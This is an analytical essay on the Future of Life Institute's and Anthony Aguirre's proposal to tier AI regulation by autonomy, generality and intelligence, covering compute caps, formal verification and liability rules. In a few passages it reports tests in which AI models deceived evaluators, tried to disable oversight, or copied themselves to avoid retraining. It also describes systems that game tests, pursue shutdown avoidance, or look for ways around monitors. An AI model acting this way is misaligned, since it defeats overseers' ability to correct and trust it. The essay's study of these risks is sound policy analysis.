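# Tiering AI Oversight by Autonomy, Generality and Intelligence

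## The three properties and why their combination is singled out

The three-property test is a proposed rule for deciding how strictly governments should regulate an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A regulator counts how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) the system is strong in, and sets the developer's duties by that count. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for binding safety rules on AI, published the rule in February 2025. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, published a fuller version under his own name a month later. Both versions have five tiers of duties. The count determines four, and a legal maximum on computation determines the fifth.

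Each property is easy to find on its own. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024, rewritten in March 2025 as *Keep the Future Human*), Aguirre gives an auction bidding bot as an example of autonomy. It can bid all night unsupervised, but it can do nothing else, and bidding takes no great skill. His example of generality is a small language model, which can draft a letter, translate a menu or explain a point of grammar, but does none of these especially well and does nothing until somebody types a request. His example of intelligence is AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players but cannot play other board games, such as draughts.

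The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sets a threshold for each property. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope of application, performs tasks it was not specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. Intelligence here means competence at tasks, which is narrower than the everyday sense, and a system is strong in it if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best. A general system has to match them across a broad range of tasks, so the threshold for intelligence depends partly on how general the system is. The threshold is high enough to exclude GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, which FLI lists as general but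 neither autonomous nor intelligent. FLI counts OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 as both general and intelligent.

### Terms the proposal depends on

A model is a trained neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is the model and the ordinary software around it. That software may let the model search the web or use a calculator, or it may call the model repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next prompt. The same model can therefore be passive in one product and act autonomously in another.

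In training, the developer chooses a measurable goal (for language models, usually predicting the next word) and a computer adjusts the model's weights until the model does well at it. Nobody writes the resulting behavior down as instructions, which is why Aguirre describes AI as grown rather than designed. Running the finished model, called inference, is separate and has its own costs.

Engineers measure the work in both cases in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. They measure speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train GPT-4. One of the best consumer graphics cards on sale when Aguirre wrote runs at about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and would need roughly a thousand years to do 10²⁵ operations. Only organizations with large clusters of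 specialized chips can train at this scale, which is much of the reason a limit on computation looks enforceable.

In this scheme, a developer must get a license from a public authority before training or releasing a system. To get one, the developer of a more powerful system submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system's risk is below a stated level. The burden of proof lies with the developer. Aguirre wants safety guarantees to consist of a probability for some event and a reason to believe that number, as engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields.

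Strict liability applies after something has gone wrong, and makes the responsible party pay even if nobody was careless. Under ordinary fault-based liability, the injured person has to show that somebody was at fault. Courts apply strict liability to explosives and, as Aguirre notes, to wild animals, so a tiger's owner is liable for a mauling however good the fence was.

### The argument for the combination

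Aguirre claims that the most acute risks of AI come from systems that are strong in all three properties at once. He starts from humans, who can turn to almost any task, do some tasks expertly, and act without instructions for each step. In Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, he credits this combination with making humans so effective and so different from current software, and the Future of Life Institute adds that nothing else on Earth currently has it. The observation is hard to dispute, but it rests on a single example. Humans also have bodies, institutions and each other's trust, so the comparison cannot show how much of their effectiveness comes from the three properties alone.

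The argument from there to replacement is tighter. If a system lacks any one of the properties, some person keeps a job. An expert, general but passive system needs somebody to decide what to ask and to act on the answer. An autonomous system that is expert in only one field leaves the rest of the work undone, and an autonomous generalist of middling competence needs a supervisor. Only a system with all three properties lets an employer replace the person entirely. OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FLI quotes, includes the same three: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Aguirre also cites economic modeling by Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which productivity and wages rise together as firms automate more of each job, up to a point, after which productivity keeps rising and wages collapse. This is decent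 support for some kind of threshold, but the threshold in the modeling is a share of work automated, and it need not coincide with a system acquiring its third property.

The claim about control needs the most argument. Aguirre argues that developers have no method, even in theory, for making a system reliably value what people value; they can only train it to behave as if it did. He argues that a competent agent would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown because both help with almost any goal. To show how speed adds to the problem, he asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does. Autonomy allows a system to act on an unwanted goal, generality gives it more ways to pursue that goal, and competence makes those ways work. Aguirre also reports tests in which existing models deceived their evaluators, tried to disable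 oversight, or copied themselves elsewhere to avoid retraining. These results support his worry, but he calls the models relatively passive, and if so, the trouble starts before all three properties are strong.

Two further steps are closer to assumptions. One is the move from expert-level AI to AI far beyond it. Aguirre allows that autonomous, general AI at the level of human experts "could be manageable", because the world already more or less copes with many clever people who have their own plans. In his account, the catastrophe comes later, when AGI designs its own successors and competition pushes developers on to AI that far exceeds people, or superintelligence. He gives reasons to expect this but says it is not inevitable, and that people could still curtail it if few parties held AGI and none of them felt pressure to race. A reader who thinks the runaway is avoidable has less reason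 to believe that adding the third property sharply raises the risk. FLI partly answers this by arguing that a machine with human-level abilities would already be more dangerous than any one human, since its operators or the machine itself could copy it and speed it up.

Counting the properties also assumes that they are equally important. A system with autonomy and intelligence scores two, the same as a system with generality and intelligence. Nothing in the comparison with humans supports this assumption.

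### Harm from one or two properties

The best reply to Aguirre is that people can do terrible harm with a machine that lacks one of the three properties, because they can supply the missing one themselves. In an example Aguirre himself gives, someone who wants a chemical weapon today must find a team of chemists, pay them, and persuade them to commit a serious crime. A passive system that had expert knowledge and would not refuse the request would remove that obstacle, and the user would supply the autonomy.

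Aguirre acknowledges this and discusses the case among the risks that remain even if nobody ever builds AGI, alongside scams by machines that imitate people, persuasion tailored to a single target, and large job losses over several years. In a note he adds that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The exception is sensible, but counting properties doesn't justify it, because it depends on a judgment about what somebody could do with the system.

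Aguirre's defense is that these dangers differ in kind from the danger of AGI, as a chainsaw differs from a pet tiger, because a chainsaw is dangerous but has no plans. When a person directs the harm, the authorities can deter them, cut off their access or arrest them, and societies have long practice at this. This is a good argument about loss of control, but a much weaker one about misuse on a very large scale, since an epidemic can be just as large when someone starts it deliberately. Aguirre also concedes that once a developer releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably strip out its safeguards, so he wants strong restrictions on such releases. The count seems to be a reasonable guide to how hard a system would be to control, but a poor guide to how much damage a determined person could do with it.

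### From dangerous capabilities to property counts

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* on 30 October 2023, two days before an international AI summit in Britain. The policy sorted AI systems into four levels by computation and by dangerous capability, and either trigger was enough to put a system in a level. The levels took their name, AI Safety Levels (ASL), from the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment by the AI company Anthropic. FLI based the capability triggers for the lower three levels on Anthropic's and attached legally binding duties to them. Neither FLI nor Aguirre initially sorted systems by how many of the three properties they had.

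| Level | Computation trigger | Capability trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None | Negligible potential for harm, such as a program that only plays chess | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | None | Early signs of dangerous abilities, such as bioweapon instructions too unreliable to be useful | Registration with a national authority | Safety audits by national authorities |
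| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ FLOP | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse over search engines or textbooks, or low-level autonomy, or a "very capable" model under the EU's AI Act | National approval of a safety plan | National approval of an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Potential to enable AGI, meaning expert-level performance on all economically valuable cognitive tasks | International approval of a safety plan | Formal proof that the model meets its specifications, certified internationally |

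Developers of anything above ASL-1 would be liable for harm their models contributed to, including harm that followed a leak or an open release. FLI also called for an immediate pause on every system that fell short of the standards, whereas it read Anthropic's policy as letting companies continue as long as they considered their own work safe. The computation figures in the table were triggers for duties, not ceilings. A developer could in principle exceed 10²⁷ FLOP by satisfying an international agency (or the UN Security Council, until governments had set up the agency). When FLI compared its policy with rival proposals, it marked its own as lacking compute limits.

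Aguirre's essay, first published in November 2023, instead relied on computation limits. He proposed an indefinite hard cap on the total computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on how fast the network runs. He had considered limits based on capability or risk but thought them complicated to define and implement, though he expected regulators to need them for weaker systems. Computation had proved a good proxy for the capability of general-purpose models, auditors could count it, and the necessary chips were scarce and came from a handful of firms. In the February 2024 version, Aguirre already distinguished generality from capability but did not single out autonomy. He listed "agency" as one of fourteen human abilities that AI still did badly, and estimated a 90% chance that a combination of known techniques would supply it.

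FLI introduced the count of the three properties on 6 February 2025 and changed 10²⁷ FLOP from a trigger into a prohibition. Aguirre's March rewrite used the same five tiers, with somewhat different duties, and added liability rules. He argued that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that unless governments set the cap quite low, developers could build an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society without reaching it. He therefore kept the cap chiefly as a barrier to superintelligence and used the three properties to govern systems that might come before it.

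Under the count, the regulator looks more at what kind of system a developer has built and less at what somebody might do with it. A narrow, passive model that substantially helps its user design a pathogen belonged in ASL-3 under the 2023 policy, and its developer needed an approved safety plan before training. By the count alone, the same model scores one, and the Future of Life Institute asks for audits before release but nothing before training. Autonomy also matters less than it did. Even a low level of it could put a system in ASL-3, whereas strong autonomy without the other two properties now puts a system in the second-lowest tier.

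The advantage is that the regulator no longer needs to list dangers in advance. A system with all three properties gets the strictest treatment short of prohibition, even if nobody has yet thought of the particular harm it might do. FLI's stated aim was also to spare narrow, lower-risk products from heavy requirements. The developer of a system with two strong properties must still show that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level, but harm is considered only for systems that the count has already placed that high.

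### Tool AI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Aguirre want companies to build "Tool AI" instead. FLI defines this as AI that people can control with a level of assurance that matches its risk tier. Read literally, this definition would include a system strong in all three properties if its developer could prove mathematically that the system was controllable and would never resist being turned off. Aguirre's definition, in the Keep the Future Human summary, is narrower. It allows Tool AI to be extremely capable, but not to combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

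Aguirre's first requirement for control is that people stay centrally involved in what the system does and keep the key decisions. The second is that where the system acts on its own, its developer can guarantee limits on what it can do. Passive "oracles" that only answer questions would qualify, as would groups of components, none close to AGI, that exchange their work in a form people can read. He thinks humanity would lose surprisingly little by stopping at such systems. One piece of evidence is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. Protein folding is a favorable case, though, because researchers can define a right answer precisely, and narrow training works best on such problems.

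Aguirre is less confident that developers can keep the properties separate. He writes that pushing hard on any one of them tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

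## The five tiers in their two published versions

Aguirre's doubt about keeping the three properties apart matters for the tiers because adding one property to a finished system moves the system up a tier. The Future of Life Institute's table is in its February text, and Aguirre's is Appendix D of Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. The tables give the triggers and the requirements for developers before training in almost the same words, but their requirements before deployment differ. Both call for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures, either from outside (black-box) or with access to its code and weights (white-box).

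| Tier | Trigger | Before training (both) | Before deployment (FLI) | Before deployment (Aguirre) | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the three properties strong | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |
| RT-1 | One strong | Nothing | Qualitative guarantee: safety audits with both kinds of red-teaming | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use | National authorities in every country of use |
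| RT-2 | Two strong | Registration | Quantitative guarantee: the company's own assessment that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level | A safety case for the same bound, plus independent audits with both kinds of red-teaming | The developer's national authority before training; authorities in every country of use before deployment |
| RT-3 | All three strong | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal guarantee: formal verification of cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and robustness to malicious use | A safety case for the same bound as in RT-2 and for the same four specifications, plus alignment with human values | As in RT-2, except that Aguirre names no authority for deployment |
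| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in inference | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | International agreement, which alone can lift the cap |

Aguirre's version is more lenient at the low end of the scale. FLI's 2023 policy put no duties on a program that only plays chess. Under the 2025 text, a chess program that beats grandmasters is strong in intelligence and needs an audit in every country where people can play it. Aguirre's "potentially" avoids this absurd result, but it makes the duty depend on risk and use. The count was supposed to make that judgment about harm unnecessary.

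His version of RT-2 is stricter than FLI's. In FLI's version, the company writes the assessment and the authorities approve it, but FLI doesn't list the audits it includes in RT-1. FLI may have meant the duties to accumulate from tier to tier, but this is unclear from the table. FLI models RT-2 on nuclear power, where government-appointed experts must approve a company study that puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. It gives no such figure for AI.

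For an open-weight model, "every country of use" means every country, because anyone can download it. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre rules out any exemption for such models. Read literally, both tables give every national authority a veto over the open release of a system with two strong properties.

In RT-3, FLI requires a mathematical proof, while Aguirre requires a safety case. Aguirre's list of specifications has one extra item, a guarantee of "alignment with human values", which by his own argument nobody knows how to give.

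### Two changes of wording

FLI judges strong autonomy only by what a system can already do unsupervised. Aguirre also counts any system that "can easily be made to perform" such work. This difference determines who is responsible for agent software, which turns a passive model into an autonomous system. Suppose one company releases a general expert model that only answers questions, and a second company writes software that lets it run by itself. Under FLI's wording, the first company's model is RT-2, and the second company has built an RT-3 system from it. Under Aguirre's wording, the model was already RT-3 when the first company released it, if it was easy to make autonomous.

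Aguirre's wording is better for safety because writing agent software costs far less than training a large model, and a regulator would have less trouble finding the few companies that train such models than everyone who might write a program around one. But he gives no measure of "easily" in money, time or skill. A broad reading could cover nearly every general expert model, leaving almost none in RT-2. His liability rules phrase the same idea differently, requiring a passive system to stay passive "even under modest modification", so a court and a licensing authority could reach different conclusions about the same model.

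The second change concerns RT-4. FLI prohibits a system that uses more than the permitted computation. Aguirre's trigger is "Any model that also exceeds" either limit, which could cover a model in any tier or only a model that has all three properties. On the second reading, the table would not prohibit an enormous passive model. The main text favors the first reading, since Aguirre asks there for a hard limit on the computation behind any AI model's output and attaches no condition about properties. The ambiguity would be minor in most of the table, but RT-4 defines what is prohibited, and Aguirre writes that definitions for prohibited development should be "as crisp as possible".

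### What the count discards

Three yes-or-no scores make eight possible combinations, but the count has only four possible results.

| Strong properties | Tier | What the tier number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| None | RT-0 | How close each property is to the line |
| Autonomy | RT-1 | Unsupervised mistakes, within one kind of task |
| Generality | RT-1 | Amateur help with almost anything, on request |
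| Intelligence | RT-1 | Expert help in one field, which may be a dangerous one |
| Autonomy and generality | RT-2 | An agent of middling skill that can attempt almost anything |
| Autonomy and intelligence | RT-2 | An expert agent that cannot leave its field |
| Generality and intelligence | RT-2 | An expert adviser in most fields, which agent software might turn into an RT-3 system |
| All three | RT-3 | How far the system exceeds human experts |

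FLI explains the tiers with a diagram in which systems carry less risk the further they are from the center, where all three properties overlap. Counting properties therefore measures distance from AGI by how many a system still lacks. That makes sense if AGI is the main fear, but some properties are much harder to add than others. An expert agent in one field and a general expert model are both one property short of RT-3. The agent lacks only generality, and its developer would probably have to build a new system to add it. The model lacks only autonomy, which a programmer may be able to add without changing the model.

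Yes-or-no scoring also discards differences in degree. Suppose a regulator scored each property out of 100 and called it strong at 70, a scale that neither FLI nor Aguirre proposes. Scores of 71 and 100 would count the same. A system with 69 in all three properties would face no requirements, while one with 71 in autonomy and 10 in the other two would need an audit under FLI's rules. A system with 71 in all three would hardly differ from the first, yet its developer would have to produce a formal proof.

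The intelligence threshold is also odd because it is higher for a general system than for a narrow one. An expert chemistry model scores one point for intelligence. If further training enables it to do a mediocre job of most other tasks as well, it gains a point for generality but loses the one for intelligence, because a general system must match experts across a broad range. The model therefore stays in RT-1, even though it has kept all its chemistry knowledge and can do much more.

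Even so, there is a good case for a crude rule. A weighted score would need agreed scales and weights, but nobody has the accident records to estimate them, and companies would lobby over every number. Legislators can understand three yes-or-no questions. Companies can also try to answer them while still designing a product, when a reason to leave out one of the properties is most useful.

Classifying a system too high does fairly little damage at RT-2, because the duty there is to estimate harm. For example, FLI lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play board games and video games, as both general and intelligent, which puts it in RT-2. Its developer could presumably show easily that a games program is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Classifying a system too low is worse, because developers in RT-1 don't have to quantify the harm. The obvious fix is to treat the tier set by the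 count as a minimum and let authorities move a system up when they see a specific danger. Aguirre suggests roughly this for an expert virology model.

### The case for demanding proof

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification on every permitted input, whereas testing only samples the inputs. Engineers have verified substantial software in this way, including the core of an operating system called seL4. FLI rests its RT-3 requirement on an argument by Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. (Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, also co-founded FLI.)

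Their argument starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The checker for MetaMath, a large library of formal mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of code. An AI could therefore write both a program and the proof that it is safe, and people would need to trust only the checker, not the AI. They also argue that neural networks are unusually good at learning how to do a task, but once a network has learned a method, ordinary software could in principle carry it out just as efficiently. Developers could therefore use networks to discover methods, rewrite the methods as ordinary code, prove properties of the code, and deploy only the code. Finally, manufacturers would build chips that run only programs with a valid proof.

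Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems deployed under this plan "will generally not be neural networks", because the inside of a language model looks too messy to verify. By their prediction, today's kind of AI would fail FLI's standard, which is based on their paper.

Rewriting is the hard step. A model might put its own knowledge into code, but Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a machine able to do this thoroughly may already have to be an AGI, and some researchers think that would be too late. The alternative is to have a second AI study the network's internals and extract the method. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated tool that turned a network trained to add into readable code. A proof then established that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. He called it a toy example. Unlike addition, most of what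 a general agent does has no exact definition.

They also claim that proof is the only way to ensure safety. They argue from a theorem of Gödel's that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AGI may find that way. The logic holds for a fully specified machine with a finite number of states. But even when a proof exists, people may be unable to find it, since the shortest one may be too long to write down. The theorem also doesn't apply to a property that nobody has stated formally.

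*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says a guarantee about the real world would need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically what the AI's outputs would cause, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit. The paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing and automated attacks are in the lower half, a sound upper bound on that probability is level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read is level 10. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees.

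There are good reasons for wanting more than tests. OpenAI's evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. About a quarter of the bridges Americans built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Tests also cannot easily rule out that a system recognizes the test and behaves well only until it is over.

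But every such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million per step, the guaranteed probability drops to about 37% over a million steps, and an agent that runs unattended for months could take that many.

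FLI's four specifications differ greatly in difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, and Dalrymple and colleagues list hardware with a provable remote kill switch among the tasks researchers could take on early. A developer might verify the software and kill switch around a network that nobody understands.

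Controllability is much harder, because FLI wants a proof that the system will never resist being turned off. Resistance would have to include talking an operator out of pressing the switch, so the world model would have to cover people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anybody can model human behavior both accurately and intelligibly. They propose specifying a set of things a person might do and proving safety for each. Against a persuasive machine, that set would have to include the operator deciding to help it. Proving robustness to malicious use would also require somebody to define harm and predict what a user will do with each answer.

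### Objections

Doubts about the whole idea predate the current wave of language models. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that any AGI simple enough to prove safe would need too much computing power to build. He also pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when our understanding of physics changes.

Dickson (2024) makes the fullest objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He first argues that proofs are about symbols, which somebody has to connect to the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software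 accounts for only around a fifth of the risk.

His other points concern scale. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The data needed to simulate a body would also be missing. Google researchers took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

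A commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the advocates made. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and a machine can check an order against a list without simulating anybody. They also accept bounds on probability where a full proof cannot be achieved. The reply is a fair defense of their paper but a weaker defense of FLI, because RT-3 asks for formal verification of controllability and robustness to malicious use, which FLI calls mathematical proof. Dickson's objections therefore apply more directly to the license condition than to the research he was criticizing.

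Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar complaint about biology, where he thinks the proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but thinks a company that built only such software could not compete with one that built generally capable AI. A law that bound everyone would remove that competitive disadvantage.

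The exchange continued under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense by one of the position paper's authors. One commenter asked how anyone would build a model of human psychology that was certain to include everything a person might do. Another agreed that much of the program was at a very early stage, but thought AI-written proofs could greatly improve software security.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

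The advances have come in software. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. Language models are good at proposing plausible proofs, and their errors do little harm because a checking program rejects any wrong proof. This is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023, and it makes their plan more credible than it was when Dickson wrote.

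Funding has shifted in the same direction. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a program called Safeguarded AI, led first by Dalrymple and later by Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that, because frontier models had advanced so quickly, the program would stop investing in its own specialized AI and instead broaden its mathematical tools for the next generation of AI to use. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. People can write down the specification in those fields.

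Proofs about the networks themselves have come much more slowly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the basic obstacle is having to show that a property holds for every possible input, when the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of only twenty fragments. A verifier that can only feed in prompts and watch the answers must, in the worst case, try them all. Researchers can do better when a compact rule describes the permitted inputs, but a general assistant accepts anything a user can type. Forcing the whole network to respond smoothly to small changes would make proofs easier, but it would also make the network less able to draw the sharp distinctions it needs.

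Researchers have therefore proved narrower things:

- *BEAVER* (2025) gives sound results about the probabilities of a language model's outputs, down to a chosen tolerance. It accounts for every output more likely than the tolerance. Long answers are a problem, because a hundred-fragment answer in which each fragment has a 90% chance still has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000.
- *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) derives exact certificates for guardrail classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests. It does this by isolating the classifier's final stage, so the certificate does not cover the larger network that turns text into the numbers this stage receives.
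- *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports monitors that check an agent's behavior against formal rules within milliseconds, and others that warn of a violation tens of seconds ahead. Turning ordinary instructions into formal rules remains a bottleneck, and so does scale.

The monitors may be the most useful of these for a regulator, since they work on the kinds of agents people actually build. But a monitor enforces only the rules people have written, and it does not show that an agent will never look for a way around them.

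### What the RT-3 license amounts to

No present neural network could meet FLI's standard for RT-3, so in practice the license would ban the deployment of any AGI that consists of neural networks until someone built a verified alternative. FLI would probably accept this description. It writes that "we have no idea how to control" AGI, and it hopes the requirement will push companies to invent systems that can meet it.

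The scheme then has two bans, but only RT-4 has a clear trigger, a quantity that auditors can count. RT-3 depends on three judgments about a system's properties. Aguirre wanted crisp definitions because governments have to verify and enforce a prohibition, and he thought gray areas were tolerable only for systems that regulators would manage. A company whose model is borderline on one property has a strong incentive to dispute that judgment, because if it loses, it must replace a probability estimate with a proof that nobody can write.

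The ban also covers less than it seems to. A developer needs approval for a safety and security plan before training an RT-3 system, but needs the proof only at deployment. Neither table makes clear whether use by a company's own staff counts as deployment. If it does not, a company could train an AGI under an approved plan and use it to design its successor, which is the development Aguirre fears most. His main text is stricter than his appendix on this point. There he calls for quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before *development* at the top tier, and warns against building systems first and judging their safety afterwards.

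Aguirre's version of RT-3 gives the authorities more discretion. A safety case can rest on a bounded probability, so an official who accepts the bound can grant a license. Tegmark proposes something similar in his talk, where he would outlaw AGI "without quantitative safety bounds at least". This is easier to defend as a legal standard because engineers in other industries produce such bounds. But no one has an accepted way to calculate the probability that an AGI escapes control, so the result would depend heavily on the official, who could refuse every applicant or approve a number with little evidence behind it.

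### Reception, and the Oxford findings on risk tiers

FLI's web page still had the February 2025 text in July 2026, so Aguirre's March version remains the closest thing to a revision. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds criticized the research behind RT-3 but not the counting rule. Aguirre also endorses a stricter alternative, *A Narrow Path*, which would replace graduated restrictions with outright bans and put all frontier development under one international body. He thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

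The most useful comparison is with *Risk Tiers*, a memo by Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) that does not mention the three-property test. It reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened to work out how authorities and companies should build risk tiers. Caputo, Campos and colleagues define a tier by expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In one of their illustrations, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might both be unacceptable. Where nobody can estimate such numbers, they would use detailed scenarios. They would use capabilities alone only where scenarios also fail, so the three-property count most resembles their last resort.

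The order of the steps also differs. On the Oxford approach, assessors first estimate the harm, considering who might misuse the system and how capable those people are. This estimate determines the system's tier, and the developer can then bring it down a tier by adding safeguards. Under the count, the tier comes first, and the estimate of harm begins only in RT-2. The developer can lower the tier only by weakening a property, so a better filter against dangerous requests does not affect it.

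Caputo and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer. Since every measurement has some error, a borderline system should go into the higher tier, and the buffer should be wider for more severe tiers. This would move the earlier example, the system that scores 69 in everything, into the higher tier. It would also hold more systems to a standard that no network can meet, so FLI would need to be fairly sure of its measurements before adopting the buffer.

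Caputo and colleagues' advice on timing would be easier to adopt. They want assessors to classify a system before training, at checkpoints during it, after it, and again after release if new software or new attack methods have changed what people can do with the system. The three-property scheme needs a similar process because the RT-3 duties start before training, when there is no system to examine. Caputo and colleagues think developers can make reasonable forecasts from the planned computation, data and design, although models that reason at length before answering have made the final level harder to predict. Aguirre uses the phrase "can easily be made" to try to account in advance for changes that they would handle by reassessing the system.

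Expected harm is a better basis for tiers when someone can estimate it. Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are a promising case, because security teams already report incidents and smaller attacks will probably come before larger ones. But they admit that the severity of losing control over an AI seems difficult to estimate, and FLI and Aguirre designed the count of properties for that danger. A regulator could estimate harm for misuse, count properties for loss of control, and apply the higher of the two tiers.

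## Liability that is strictest where all three properties meet

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre puts liability first and licensing second. Any licensing scheme needs an agency, trained staff and agreed standards, and he doubts that governments can produce them in time. He notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to get from proposal into force. He thinks a legislature could change liability much faster, because developers are already liable for damage they cause. It would only have to make that liability stricter for the most dangerous systems, and detailed standards could follow.

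Liability would work mainly by changing what companies decide to build. A company that expects to pay for any harm its AGI causes, and whose directors risk prison, has good reason not to build one until it can control it. Aguirre hopes most companies would hold off. But he doesn't think liability is the right way to prevent large-scale harm in the long run, and he wants agencies like those that regulate aviation and medicines to take over. After that, a developer that follows the regulations would go back to ordinary fault-based liability.

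This handover weakens victims' claims just when an AGI could reach the public. Before licensing exists, victims can collect damages without proving fault. Afterwards, if a licensed AGI escapes control, victims have to prove that someone was careless, and the developer can cite the official's approval in its defense. That is harder to accept under Aguirre's version of RT-3, where the license may rest on a mistaken estimate, than under FLI's, which requires a proof.

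### The rules for systems with all three properties

Appendix C of Keep the Future Human proposes a statute that would class creating and operating a highly general, capable and autonomous system as "abnormally dangerous", a category from American accident law. The default would then be strict, joint and several liability for any harm the system causes. If one company trained the system and another hosted it, the victim could collect the full damages from either company, and the one that paid would have to recover the other's share itself. Aguirre wants this because many parties may contribute to one AI system, and it is hard to tell whose mistake caused the harm.

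The rule applies to companies that create, provide or host a model, but not to end users. A developer would therefore be liable even for harm that a user had asked the model to cause, although the user would remain liable under ordinary law.

Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre adds personal liability because lawsuits take years and usually end in fines that barely affect a large company. He also wants courts to be able to halt training or operation, since damages are of little use after a catastrophe. The statute would define when a judge may do this, but Aguirre specifies only that there must be a high risk of harm to the public.

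### The safe harbors

A developer can escape strict liability by showing any one of five things about its system:

- **Low computation.** The developer trains and runs it below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10²⁶ FLOP in training and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in operation.
- **Weakness.** It is roughly below human expert level at the tasks it is intended for.
- **Narrowness.** It has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, for which the developer specifically designed and trained it.
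- **Passivity.** It can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- **Demonstrated safety.** It is provably safe, or a risk analysis puts the expected harm at a negligible level.

For low computation, the developer only has to supply credible estimates. The other four require a safety case, which a public agency or an accredited auditor must approve.

The definition of weakness has a loophole because it is based on the tasks the developer intended, whereas a system's rating in Aguirre's licensing table depends on the tasks it does best. A system intended to design jet engines might qualify as weak because it was worse than good engineers, even if it matched experts in chemistry, law and hacking.

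Licensing duties increase with each of the three properties a system has, whereas strict liability applies in full or not at all.

| System | Liability | License |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in one property | Fault-based | RT-1 |
| Strong in two properties | Fault-based | RT-2 |
| Strong in all three, trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Strict | RT-3 |
| Strong in all three, but below both computation thresholds | Fault-based | RT-3 |
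| Strong in all three, with an approved demonstration of safety | Fault-based | RT-3 |

If a passive expert adviser gets RT-2 approval and then helps somebody make a weapon, the victims must still prove fault. The developer will probably cite its approved safety case as evidence of reasonable care.

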